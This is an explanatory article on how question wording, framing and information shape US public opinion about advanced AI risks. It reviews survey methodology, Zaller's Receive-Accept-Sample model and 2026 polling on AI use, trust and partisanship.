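# How information and framing change public opinion on the risks of advanced AI

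## What a survey answer about advanced AI can show

Public opinion on advanced AI is what ordinary people expect, fear and want from AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most tasks, including artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. Governments, companies and campaigners learn what people think mainly from surveys. Most people have thought little about the subject, so their answers depend partly on how the question is presented.

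Two American polls from 2026 suggest how much answers can depend on the question. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument around the start of June, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Four months later, 73% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The dates and populations differ a little, but the larger difference is that one poll asked about likelihood and the other about concern. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can truthfully call it unlikely and also be concerned about it. Only 6% of The Argument's voters named AI as one of their two top issues, so a journalist could use these polls to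 write either that most Americans fear for human survival or that almost none of them care.

Some findings are similar across different question wordings. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), written for the Associated Press, reports that 64% of respondents in an October poll said AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

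### Weakly held opinions

Many people may have no opinion on a policy question until an interviewer asks for one. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, drew this conclusion from surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions several times between 1956 and 1960. Many people changed sides between interviews. Yet answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, which should not happen if people were gradually changing their minds. Converse proposed that on some issues one group held firm views while everyone else picked a side more or less at random each time. These random answers became known as "nonattitudes". Converse wrote that such people "do not have meaningful beliefs", even on issues that political elites had fought over for years (quoted in Zaller and Feldman, 1992).

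Others blamed the questions. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) estimated that vague wording alone accounted for nearly all the instability Converse had seen. A person with a steady, moderate view can answer a vague question either way. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability?*, a recent Harvard paper, returns to this unresolved dispute. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, the paper found little support for either explanation. About 23% of answers flipped when the questions were asked again, almost the same as in a 1948 study. The political scientist John Zaller's model offers a third possible explanation, that people hold conflicting reasons and answer from whichever come to mind.

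Opinions on AI look only moderately stable. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pollsters interviewed the same Americans twice, four months apart. Their answers correlated at 0.64 on AI's expected impact on the country and at 0.55 on building data centers nearby. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 that the first answers were no help in predicting the second.

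People will give opinions on policies and objects that do not exist, but they do so much less often when the survey offers a "not sure" or "no opinion" option, according to Krosnick's (1999) review of the field, *Survey Research*. The option does not make the remaining answers more reliable, however. People also choose it because they feel torn, did not understand the question, or want to save effort. The share who say "not sure" about superintelligence is therefore a poor measure of how many people have no view of it.

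### What can move an answer

A questionnaire can change answers by defining the technology, supplying new information, framing the subject or limiting the alternatives. To explain a shift in answers, researchers have to separate these effects, but a single paragraph of survey text often combines several of them.

A definition changes what people are judging. This is a particular problem with AI because "AI is not just one thing," according to Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. Researchers have asked about chatbots, facial recognition, self-driving cars, AI in medicine, algorithms, robots and AI in general, with few agreed measures for comparing the results. Many surveys in the review's database, which covers 2014 to 2023, assume that respondents are familiar with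 AI without checking.

The technology that a survey question refers to also keeps changing. Pew has asked about concern and excitement in the same words since 2021, when 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited. ChatGPT came out after the 2021 survey, so a respondent in 2026 probably pictured something quite different from a respondent in 2021. The rise to 52% combines changes in people's opinions with changes in what they were picturing, and the polls alone cannot separate the two.

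People answering the same question on the same day can also have different things in mind. In 2025, Ipsos found Americans about evenly split on whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found five times as many people concerned as excited. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, asked 500 US adults whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed that AI products and services have more benefits and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

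Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about entirely determined the outcome. The design cannot support that conclusion, because nobody assigned respondents to think about society, and those who did so may have been gloomier to begin with. People who have to explain an answer may also come up with reasons that fit it. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults about AI's effects on society and on their own lives. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 16% expected a positive impact on society and 40% a negative one, compared with 23% and 31% for their own lives. These respondents were also gloomier about society than about their own lives, but the gap was far smaller than the one Second Raven found.

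An information effect is a change in survey answers caused by facts or arguments that respondents did not have before. Whether information is new depends on the respondent. For example, leaders of some AI companies called for a slowdown in 2026. Mentioning this in a survey gives new information to respondents who missed the news, but only reminds the others of it.

For the people who already knew, the sentence works as a frame, making one aspect of the subject stand out over others. There are two kinds of frames, and they show different things about public opinion. One kind restates the same facts. Caltech researchers randomly split a sample into thirds and told each third how much electricity a very large data center uses, with different comparisons for each (one was the monthly use of 100,000 homes or of a new aluminum smelter). More than 60% opposed having such a center nearby, and the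 choice of comparison made little difference. A large difference would have been a reason to doubt how solid the opinions were, because the facts were the same in each version.

Other frames stress different facts. Someone who has just read about job losses has different facts to weigh from someone who has just read about medical research, so they may reasonably answer differently. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes both kinds of text in one experiment. Some participants read briefing packets that described AI systems in either human-like or neutral language. A separate group read articles about severe, large-scale risks to society, partly to check whether a single reading session can shift views at all. The risk articles probably contained facts that were new to some readers, so any effect they had would mix framing with information. Researchers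 can reduce this confusion by asking people beforehand what they already know, though the question may itself bring the subject to mind.

The last influence is the list of answers. Krosnick reports that people tend to choose from the options offered even when their own view is missing. Pew lets respondents say that they are "equally concerned and excited", and 37% did so in June 2026. Without that option, most of them would have had to pick a side. Readers can also be misled when a report leaves out the middle answer. In a British example from Dreksler and colleagues, 43% thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. A report that gave only the last two figures would make it sound as if pessimism had a two-to-one lead.

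The order of the answers also affects which one people choose. People favor options near the top of a list on a screen or on paper, but more often favor the last ones when an interviewer reads the list aloud. Pew Research Center (2026) deals with this by rotating its first two answers and always putting the answer that takes the middle position last.

Some people agree with whatever statement they see, which biases agree/disagree questions. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Across ten studies that Krosnick summarizes, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In eight others, 14% more people agreed with a statement than chose the same view when it was offered alongside an alternative. Krosnick puts the average effect at about 10 points. The effect is larger when questions are hard and respondents are tired, so it is likely to affect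 answers about superintelligence. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a statement in favor of AI, which may explain part of the difference between its result and Pew's. The usual remedy is a forced choice, in which respondents see both positions and pick one.

### How a survey experiment works

A survey experiment measures how a text or question changes opinion by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups. Asking people directly whether a text affected them is unreliable, because they may not know or may not say. One group, the control group, usually gets no text or a neutral one. Because people are assigned at random, the groups should be alike in age, politics, prior knowledge and everything else, apart from chance differences. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, from the governance and politics research network EGAP, explains that any difference in their answers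 larger than chance would produce therefore comes from the text or question.

Two polls taken at different times lack this protection. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reported that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026. The wording was identical and most of the respondents were the same people. If the wording had changed, the pollsters could easily have mistaken 12 points of real change for an effect of the new words. Polls from the same month are not much safer to compare. A June 2026 poll by Milltown, covered in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), found only 34% opposed to a data center near their home and 38% in favor. That poll differed from Annenberg's in its sample and wording, and perhaps in the preceding questions,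 and we can't tell from the published percentages which of these produced the gap.

Experiments have weaknesses too. If everyone has already heard a warning about AI, the control group has too, so the measured effect will be near zero even if the warning once changed many minds. The measured effect also shrinks when respondents skim the text. The texts given to the two groups may differ in ways the researcher did not intend, such as in length or in how alarming they are. Effects found in a survey may also not carry over to ordinary life. EGAP cites work in Brazil in which information about corruption had very different effects on support for incumbents in a survey experiment and in a field experiment in the same setting.

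### How many people, and which people

Small experiments on AI opinion can easily miss real effects. If two groups of 500 people answer a yes/no question and about half of each group says yes, the standard error of the difference between them is √(0.5 × 0.5/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/500), or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about ±6 points. The margin for either group alone is narrower (±4.4 points), and readers often use it by mistake when they compare two percentages.

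Researchers use the margin of error to interpret a result, and statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, to plan a study. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² people, where d is the true effect written as a fraction. Detecting a 5-point effect (d = 0.05) therefore takes about 1,570 people per group.

| People per group | 95% margin on the difference | Smallest true effect detected with 80% power |
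|---|---|---|
| 250 | ±8.8 points | 12.5 points |
| 500 | ±6.2 points | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,570 | ±3.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 4,000 | ±2.2 points | 3.1 points |

With 500 people per group, a study has only about a 35% chance of detecting a true 5-point effect. Only differences above 6.2 points count as significant, so a study that does detect the effect will overestimate it.

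Weighting, which adjusts a sample to match the population, raises the required sample size further. In its summer survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported a design effect of 1.67, meaning that weighting inflated the variance by two-thirds. An experiment with the same design effect would need about 2,600 people per group to detect a 5-point difference. Showing that a text moves one half of the public 5 points more than the other half would take roughly four times as many people. Asking the main question both before and after the text reduces the sample needed, since each person's first answer predicts much of the second, but some people will then stick to their first answer to be consistent.

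What a survey can show depends as much on who takes part as on how many do. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. An opt-in sample is made up of volunteers, usually from an online panel, and the pollster can then use quotas or weights to make it resemble the population. Dreksler and colleagues had information on sampling for 112 studies, of which 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with some adjustment, and 43% used online samples with none.

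A low response rate need not make a survey inaccurate. Krosnick describes a comparison of forecasts for Ohio elections in which mail surveys with response rates of about 20% missed by 1.6 points on average, while telephone surveys with rates of about 60% missed by 5.2. Self-selection is harder to correct. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the think tank AI Policy Institute, gives a margin of ±4.2 points for its 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. That margin covers only chance error, and people who join web panels may also see AI differently from people of the same age, education and vote who don't join.

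An opt-in sample is less of a problem for an experiment than for a poll. Random assignment still makes the groups comparable, so the difference between them is a sound estimate of the text's effect on the people who took part. The estimate also applies to the whole country if the text would change other people's opinions about as much. That assumption is risky with AI, because people on online panels have probably used it and read about it more than average, and may already know what a warning tells them.

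## Predicting who will change their mind: Zaller's model

A warning about AI can change people's opinions only if they hear it and believe it. The American political scientist John Zaller built a model of public opinion around these two conditions in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In his Receive-Accept-Sample (RAS) model, people receive some of the political messages around them, accept some of those, and answer survey questions from whichever accepted ideas come to mind. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, call it the most influential theory of how opinions form, although it did badly in their test. For someone planning a survey on AI, the model is mainly useful for predicting whose opinions a message will change. It makes different predictions for experiments than for real public debates.

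### The four axioms

The model's basic unit is the consideration. *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion* (Zaller, 1992) defines a consideration as any reason that might lead a person to decide an issue one way or the other. For example, the same person can hold the considerations "AI could take my daughter's job" and "AI might help cure Alzheimer's."

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) argues that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues. In a 1987 study, interviewers asked several hundred Americans for their views on government services, job guarantees and aid to black Americans, and what came to mind on each issue. When people were asked to stop and think before answering, about 75% showed some ambivalence. Among those who described their thoughts only after answering, 36% to 48% did, depending on the issue.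 One teacher wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted less because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

Zaller and Feldman's article explains how people turn mixed ideas like these into answers. The book adds an account of where the ideas come from, which gives the full model four axioms:

- Reception: the more mentally engaged people are with an issue, the more likely they are to come across political messages about it and understand them.
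- Resistance: people tend to resist arguments that conflict with their political predispositions (their values, party loyalties and other lasting leanings), but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.
- Accessibility: the more recently people have thought about a consideration, the faster it comes to mind.
- Response: people answer a survey question by taking an average of whichever considerations come to mind most easily at that moment.

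The resistance axiom is the least obvious of these. A conservative who hears a proposal to license AI developers may find it sensible, then reject it on learning that conservative leaders consider it government overreach. At first she lacked an elite cue, a signal of where prominent people stand. Uninformed people therefore generally accept whatever messages reach them, as Magazinnik notes in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides. People who follow politics closely receive more messages but also reject more of them.

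Cues about who is speaking can have large effects on opinion. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) describes an experiment in which James Kuklinski and Norman Hurley asked black respondents whether they agreed that African Americans should stop making excuses and rely more on themselves. On a five-point scale, average agreement was 2.57 when the statement came from an unnamed source, 2.97 when it was attributed to George H. W. Bush, 3.87 for Clarence Thomas and 4.11 for Jesse Jackson. A survey that attributes a warning about AI to a named person therefore measures reactions to that person as well as to the warning.

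Zaller and Feldman support the idea of accessibility with a Cold War experiment that asked whether the United States should let communist reporters work there. Only 37% of one group said yes. Interviewers first asked the other group whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, and 73% of that group then said yes to communist reporters. That extra question gave respondents no facts about Soviet journalists and presumably just made them think about fairness.

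### From considerations to answers

The book expresses the response axiom as a formula, according to Wikisum's *Zaller*, a set of unsigned notes by political science graduate students. The chance of a liberal answer is the number of liberal considerations in the person's mind divided by the number of liberal and conservative ones together. For a question on AI, with W worrying considerations and H hopeful ones, this becomes:

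chance of a worried answer = W ÷ (W + H)

Someone with 2 worrying and 6 hopeful considerations has a 2 in 8, or 25%, chance of giving a worried answer. If she reads a text and accepts 2 new worrying considerations from it, her chance rises to 4 in 10, or 40%. In a poll of 1,000 people like her, about 250 would give worried answers without the text and about 400 with it. In the model, the text makes everyone a little more likely to give a worried answer, though they all still hold more hopeful considerations than worrying ones. A newspaper might wrongly report that the text had persuaded 15% of the public.

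The formula also explains why people contradict themselves. If someone with a 25% chance of giving a worried answer takes the same survey twice, her two answers will differ 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), even if she learns nothing in between.

People with few considerations are easier to move. Someone with 1 worrying and 3 hopeful considerations also starts at 25%, but adding the same two worrying ones brings him to 50%. Someone with 10 worrying and 30 hopeful ones would reach only 29%. Zaller and Feldman found that politically aware people have more to say. On government services, the least aware group made an average of 2.3 remarks and the most aware group 4.7. A text about AI should therefore have less effect on aware people, even if they believe all of it.

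Framing can produce the same result as new information. Suppose a text gives our first respondent no new information but stops her from thinking of three of her six hopeful considerations. She now answers from 2 worrying and 3 hopeful ones, which again gives 40%. Nobody could tell from the 15-point shift alone whether she had learned something. Zaller (1992), in *Basic processes of "attitude change"*, counts a shift as attitude change only if new considerations permanently alter the balance in a person's mind, so he would count the shift caused by new information (if it lasted) but not the one caused by framing.

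The formula is a simplification, exact for people who answer from a single consideration that comes to mind at random, which Zaller and Feldman think is common when someone rarely thinks about an issue. Suppose instead that someone with 2 worrying and 6 hopeful considerations recalls three of them and goes with the majority. She would give a worried answer 11% of the time, and adding two worrying considerations would raise that to 33%. The formula predicts the same direction of change, but it can't be relied on to predict the size of an effect.

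There is some direct evidence that people answer from the ideas on their minds. In the 1987 study, the balance of people's remarks correlated with their answers at about 0.4 when they made the remarks before answering and about 0.7 when they made them afterward. Zaller and Feldman attributed much of the difference to recording errors. Some people may also have been justifying an answer they had just given, in which case the higher figure would overstate the support for the model.

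### When awareness makes people easier or harder to move

*Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) sets out a version of the model in which a person must receive a message and then accept it before their opinion changes. The chance of opinion change is therefore the chance of receiving the message times the chance of accepting it once received. Political awareness raises the chance of reception but can lower the chance of acceptance, so its overall effect depends on which influence is stronger.

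The table applies this to two situations. In the first, elites (politicians, experts and other prominent people) all support the message. In the second, the person's own party rejects it. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a survey.

| Political awareness | Reception | Acceptance, elites agree | Change, elites agree | Acceptance, own party opposed | Change, own party opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
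| Low | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

When elites agree, nobody has a cue to resist their message, so the people who hear the most of it change their minds the most. Zaller called this the mainstream pattern. His example, in *The mainstream and polarization effects* (1992), is Richard Nixon's surprise decision to impose wage and price controls in 1971, which commentators across the political spectrum welcomed. Support for controls jumped from 37% to 82% among Republican activists almost overnight, while it rose by about 10 points among the general public. This fits the model, but Republican activists were both unusually attentive and unusually loyal to Nixon, so the comparison can't separate the effect of attention from that of loyalty.

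When a party rejects the message, its moderately aware supporters change their minds most, because the least aware rarely hear it and the most aware hear it but refuse to believe it. If the other party backs the message, so that its supporters accept it at the 0.7 rate at every level of awareness, the gap between the two parties' supporters is zero at low awareness, 0.10 in the middle and 0.54 at the top. This is the polarization pattern, in which the parties divide most among the people who follow politics most closely.

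The best evidence for the model comes from cases with two opposing messages. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed American liberals became more supportive of the Vietnam War, while highly informed liberals turned against it. Zaller argues that the loud message in favor of the war reached both groups, but only the most attentive had picked up the first antiwar cues from their own side. It's hard to see why the two groups would have moved in opposite directions if liberals had simply been reasoning from their values.

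How widely a message is covered also affects whose minds it changes. If the warning in the table were covered everywhere, reception might rise to 0.8, 0.95 and 1 for people with low, middle and high awareness. Among those whose party rejected the warning, change would then be 0.56, 0.48 and 0.10, so the least aware would move most. An early warning about AI in specialist magazines could therefore persuade different people than a later one on every evening news program, even with identical wording.

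### Why experiments and campaigns move different people

In a survey experiment, the researcher shows everyone the text. If people read it, reception is close to 1 at every level of awareness, and only acceptance varies. For people whose party rejects the message, the change in the table becomes 0.7 at low awareness, 0.5 at middle awareness and 0.1 at high awareness. The effect falls steadily as awareness rises, whereas in the public debate it was largest for the middle group.

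If elites agree, acceptance is the same for everyone, so the experiment should move all three groups equally if nobody has heard the message before. But attentive people may have heard it before the survey. Suppose the public debate has already reached 20% of the low-attention group, 50% of the middle group and 90% of the high group, and that hearing the message again has no effect. With an acceptance rate of 70%, the experiment can then change only 56% of the low group (0.8 × 0.7), 35% of the middle group and 7% of the high group. This reverses the order of the debate's effects, which were 14%, 35% and 63%.

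Under Zaller's model, a campaign aimed at inattentive people could fail even if an experiment found the biggest effect among them, because the experiment removed the main obstacle, which was getting them to listen.

Wording can also remove aware people's advantage in spotting a message their party rejects. If the text tells everyone that their party's leaders oppose a policy, the least aware respondents get the cue they were missing. Their acceptance might fall from 0.7 toward 0.1, and awareness would then make little difference. A researcher who wants to know how people would respond before the parties take sides should leave party labels out. To learn what might happen afterward, the researcher can randomly add the labels to half the texts.

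### What the model predicts for AI

In Zaller's model, opposition to AI should rise with awareness among supporters of both parties when prominent people in both parties warn about AI, few people of similar standing disagree, and inattentive people miss many of the warnings. The model does not assume that informed people worry more because they understand the technology better. If leaders of both parties promoted AI instead, the most aware people should be the least opposed.

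A split by party should appear when party leaders take opposite sides and the public knows which side each party is on. Opposition should then rise with awareness among supporters of the party that warns about AI, but peak at middle awareness or fall among supporters of the party that promotes it. Researchers can easily miss this split if they don't report the parties separately. With two equally large parties and the numbers in the table, the average change would be 0.14, 0.30 and 0.36 at low, middle and high awareness. That looks like a weak mainstream pattern and hides a 0.54 gap between the parties among the most aware people.

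Such a split can reverse when the presidency passes to the other party. Zaller reports data from Michael Tesler on how many Americans considered the federal budget deficit a very important problem. Democrats were more likely to say so in 2007, under George W. Bush, and Republicans were more likely to in 2011, under Barack Obama. In both years, the gap between the parties was largest among the best informed. Worry about AI could shift from one party to the other in the same way if people come to associate the technology with whoever is president.

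Awareness should also make little difference when the warnings are so loud that everyone has heard them and no party has taken a side, or when attentive people hear more warnings and more reassurances. Someone with 2 worrying and 2 hopeful considerations has a 50% chance of giving a worried answer, and so does someone with 10 of each. But a text that added two worrying considerations would raise the first person's chance to 67% and the second's to only 55%. Awareness may also not matter if the connection between AI and people's values is so plain that nobody needs a politician to point it out. To tell these cases apart, researchers can ask survey respondents which arguments they have heard and where they think each party stands.

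It matters whether a survey measures awareness of politics or of AI. Political knowledge questions, such as which party controls the Senate, identify people who are likely to pick up party cues. Questions about AI identify people who know the technology, including programmers who use it all day but never watch political news. The reception axiom refers to engagement with the issue, but the resistance axiom requires political knowledge, so researchers should ask both types of questions before showing respondents any text.

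These predictions can also change with time. American opinion on Vietnam began in the mainstream pattern and became polarized once political leaders divided. A researcher should therefore record what party leaders are saying about AI, and how prominently, before looking at the survey results. Otherwise it is too easy to classify the debate afterward in whatever way fits the results.

### A direct test in Canada

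Dobrzynska and Blais raised this problem after testing the model on the 1988 Canadian election. The main issue was a proposed free trade agreement with the United States, which the governing Conservatives supported and both main opposition parties opposed. Pollsters interviewed about 80 new people each day of the 47-day campaign. Dobrzynska and Blais counted people as having received the parties' messages if they knew that the Conservatives wanted closer ties with the United States and the other parties did not.

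The results fit the reception half of the model fairly well. Of the most politically aware third, 65% knew the parties' positions, compared with 30% of the least aware third. As the model predicts, people's own leanings made no difference to whether they knew them. Dobrzynska and Blais had expected the gap in knowledge to grow during the campaign on such a new and technical issue, but it did not grow measurably.

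The acceptance half of the model predicted less well. Among people who knew the parties' positions, the most aware were not the most likely to follow their own leanings on free trade, although the model predicts they would be. Opinion also moved about as much among the least aware as among the most aware. Among people inclined against the agreement, the estimated chance of opposing it rose over the campaign from 28% to 87% for the least aware and from 32% to 75% for the most aware.

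This is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. The resistance axiom concerns people who lack the information to connect a message with their leanings, but the study tested acceptance only among people who knew where each party stood, and so excluded many of those who should be easiest to mislead. The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% range includes the possibility that people's leanings affected support for free trade about 60% more strongly among the most aware than among the least aware.

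A defender of the model could add that the campaign was very loud, and that a loud campaign should move the least aware people most. Dobrzynska and Blais object that the theory defines loudness and familiarity so vaguely that its supporters can explain almost any result this way. Zaller partly conceded the point in 2012, saying that so many versions of the model can fit a one-time survey that the model "isn't doing any real explanation". He considers it testable mainly when messages change over time or reach different people.

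Other researchers doubt that awareness matters as much as Zaller thought. Paul Goren found that once he corrected for random error in survey answers, poorly informed Americans connected their values to policies about as well as informed ones did. Zaller replied that much of this "error" was the ambivalence his model describes, so the correction removed the thing in dispute. When he reanalyzed some of Goren's data, applying the same correction to everyone, the connection was about 60% stronger in the best-informed third than in the least-informed third. But he accepted that information does less to connect a value with a closely related policy than to connect unrelated issues, such as abortion and global warming. This suggests that someone who distrusts big companies may not need a party cue to distrust AI companies.

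*The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion* (Enns 2007) offers a rival theory in which opinion moves more evenly across the public. If the theory is right, awareness may still help predict people's initial opinions, but it is of little use in predicting who will change their mind.

### What Zaller kept and what he gave up

In his 2012 reassessment, Zaller kept the core of the model and gave up much of the story around it. The book had included a parable about Purple Land, a country where science-minded experts develop policies and test them in open debate. Their ideas then spread through politicians and the media to the public. This was reassuring because people who followed their leaders would indirectly follow the best available expertise.

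Zaller now thinks that activists and interest groups do more than experts to start new political conflicts. Abortion is his main example. Feminists fought their way into the Democratic Party and religious conservatives into the Republican Party, against the wishes of many established members of both. The parties then took clear positions, and many of their supporters followed. Experts can still matter when they have close ties to a party's activists, as he thinks climate scientists do with liberals. Even if AI researchers agree about the risks, then, the public may not hear that they agree. People may instead hear about the risks from unions, churches, companies and campaign groups, which each have their own motives.

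Zaller also became less sure that opinions borrowed from leaders matter. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) found strong evidence that voters adopt their party's position during an election campaign, but they did not then base their votes on it. As Zaller puts it, "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it." Lenz studied only a few cases over short periods, so people may come to care more about these positions later. Still, if adding party labels to an AI question has a large effect, that may show only that respondents had no strong view of their own. Zaller came to see his Nixon example similarly, as a sign that Republican activists had opposed price controls only weakly.

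Some opinions are much harder to shape. Achen and Bartels found that Americans' views on abortion in 1982 and 1997 correlated at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 for their party loyalties. When the parties took sides on abortion, some people changed parties instead of changing their minds. Views on AI's expected impact in the Annenberg surveys correlated at 0.64, but over only four months. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most people's views on AI are still closer to the kind that leaders can move.

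Politicians tend to take positions that they expect voters to accept, so researchers who study only those positions will overestimate how much leaders can change opinion. Random assignment avoids this problem because researchers can also test messages that politicians would not try.

Polls can also miss opinions that matter later. In September 2002, 79% of Americans told Gallup that they would favor invading Iraq if the United Nations supported it, but only 37% if it did not. Many Democrats in Congress nevertheless voted to let President Bush invade without UN approval. Zaller thinks they expected voters to punish them for looking weak, despite the polls. He calls the opinions that polls miss in this way latent opinion, a term from the political scientist V. O. Key. Nobody can observe latent opinion directly, so the Democrats may have misjudged it.

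Hypothetical questions are especially poor at revealing it. In 1988, only 18% of Americans said that the United States should send troops to Saudi Arabia if Iran attacked it. Less than two years later, after Iraq had invaded neighboring Kuwait, more than 75% favored sending troops to protect the Saudis. The threat came from a different country, but Zaller's main explanation is that people could not predict how they would feel in a crisis. People have the same difficulty when pollsters ask what the government should do if advanced AI caused a disaster.

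## Testing the predictions about awareness on AI surveys

Frequent users of AI tend to expect more good from it, but people who know more about how it works are not reliably more positive or more negative. Until recently, Democrats and Republicans were similarly worried about AI, but in 2026 they disagreed sharply on some questions, especially ones involving President Trump's administration. The published polls don't show whether people who follow politics closely were the first to divide.

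Surveys also often mix political awareness with knowledge and use of AI, which makes it hard to tell which of the three matters.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

In Zaller's model, opinion on AI depends on what prominent people say about it and who is paying attention. A rival explanation is that people fear what they don't understand, so learning about AI should make them more accepting. Research on other technologies partly supports this. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) summarizes a 2015 experiment by Bolsen and Druckman in which scientific information raised support for fracking and carbon nanotubes. Politicized information lowered it, which is closer to what Zaller would expect.

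Another possibility is that people interpret new information according to their values. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in 2009 with nanotechnology, which few Americans knew much about. They gave a randomly chosen part of their sample a short, balanced description of its risks and benefits. Without the description, people with different values held similar views. Among those who read it, people who favored free markets and respect for authority became more positive, while people who favored equality and collective action became more negative. People who already knew about nanotechnology liked it more, but Kahan's group concluded that people already inclined to like technology were more likely to have read about nanotechnology.

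Using AI may change people's minds in ways that reading about it doesn't. Someone who uses a chatbot every day finds out what it is good for and how often it is wrong.

| Explanation | Who should oppose AI more | Effect of a balanced text with no party labels |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from prominent people (Zaller) | Depends on the messages; if the parties take opposite sides, their most attentive supporters differ most | Little division by party |
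| Knowledge brings acceptance | People who know less about AI, in both parties | Opposition falls |
| Values (Kahan) | People whose values make them suspicious of AI, once they learn about it | People with opposing values move apart |
| Personal use | Users or non-users, depending on their experience | Little change |

To test all four predictions, researchers would need to ask the same people about their party, values, political knowledge, knowledge of AI and use of AI, and then randomly assign the text each person reads. They would need a separate experiment to test the effect of using AI, such as giving some people a month's free access to a chatbot, because people who already like AI are more likely to start using it.

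### Using AI and knowing about it

The clearest comparison of use and knowledge predates ChatGPT. In *Adopting AI* (2023), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about self-driving cars, robotic surgery, cyber defense and autonomous weapons. In 2020 they scored people's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, based on whether they used it and whether they could answer two questions about it. Compared with low familiarity, high familiarity was associated with 9% more support for self-driving cars, 10% more for surgery and 6% more for cyber defense, with no significant difference for weapons.

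When Horowitz and colleagues separated the parts of the score, use of AI accounted for most of the relationship with support. Correct answers to the knowledge questions did not predict support for any of the four technologies. The researchers suspect that these questions were too hard, since people had to identify what counted as AI and machine learning. The result for weapons is less clear, because people who used AI at home or work were somewhat more supportive of weapons when the researchers tested the question about use on its own.

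Experience with a similar service may matter too. More than 60% of people who had used a ridesharing app supported self-driving cars, compared with 42% of those who had never used one. Horowitz and colleagues think people who already let a stranger drive them find it easier to let a machine do it. Few people have comparable experience with weapons, which could explain why familiarity made less difference there.

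In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2026 surveys, people who used AI more were more optimistic about some of its effects but not others. The table gives the June–July results for people who had not used AI in the past month, those who had used it up to "a few times", and those who had used it "many times" or almost every day.

| Opinion | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
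| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Its impact on education will be negative | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Its impact on jobs will be negative | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Its impact on privacy will be negative | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Someone who finds AI helpful for learning has little reason to feel better about its effects on jobs or privacy. If using AI made people accept it in general, heavy users should be more positive about jobs and privacy too. Age does not explain the difference in overall expectations between users and non-users. Older people use AI less but are less pessimistic about it than young people, so age should, if anything, make non-users look more optimistic.

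In the same survey, 91% of heavy users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53% of non-users, so these results can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of hearing about it. AI use can also be related to education. According to *The Politics of AI* (2026), 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for education. Researchers who compare users with non-users without asking about party and education could therefore attribute differences to AI use that are due to one of the other two.

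### Knowledge compared with trust

*Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"* (Li, Zheng and Xu, 2025) compared several explanations for people's opinions of AI in a survey of 981 US adults. Trust was the strongest predictor and knowledge the weakest, with media use and how people cope with the threats they see in AI in between. People who trusted AI companies and science were more positive about AI. People with higher science literacy were more negative, contrary to the idea that knowledge brings acceptance. However, trusting AI companies is close to having a good opinion of AI, so the two should be related.

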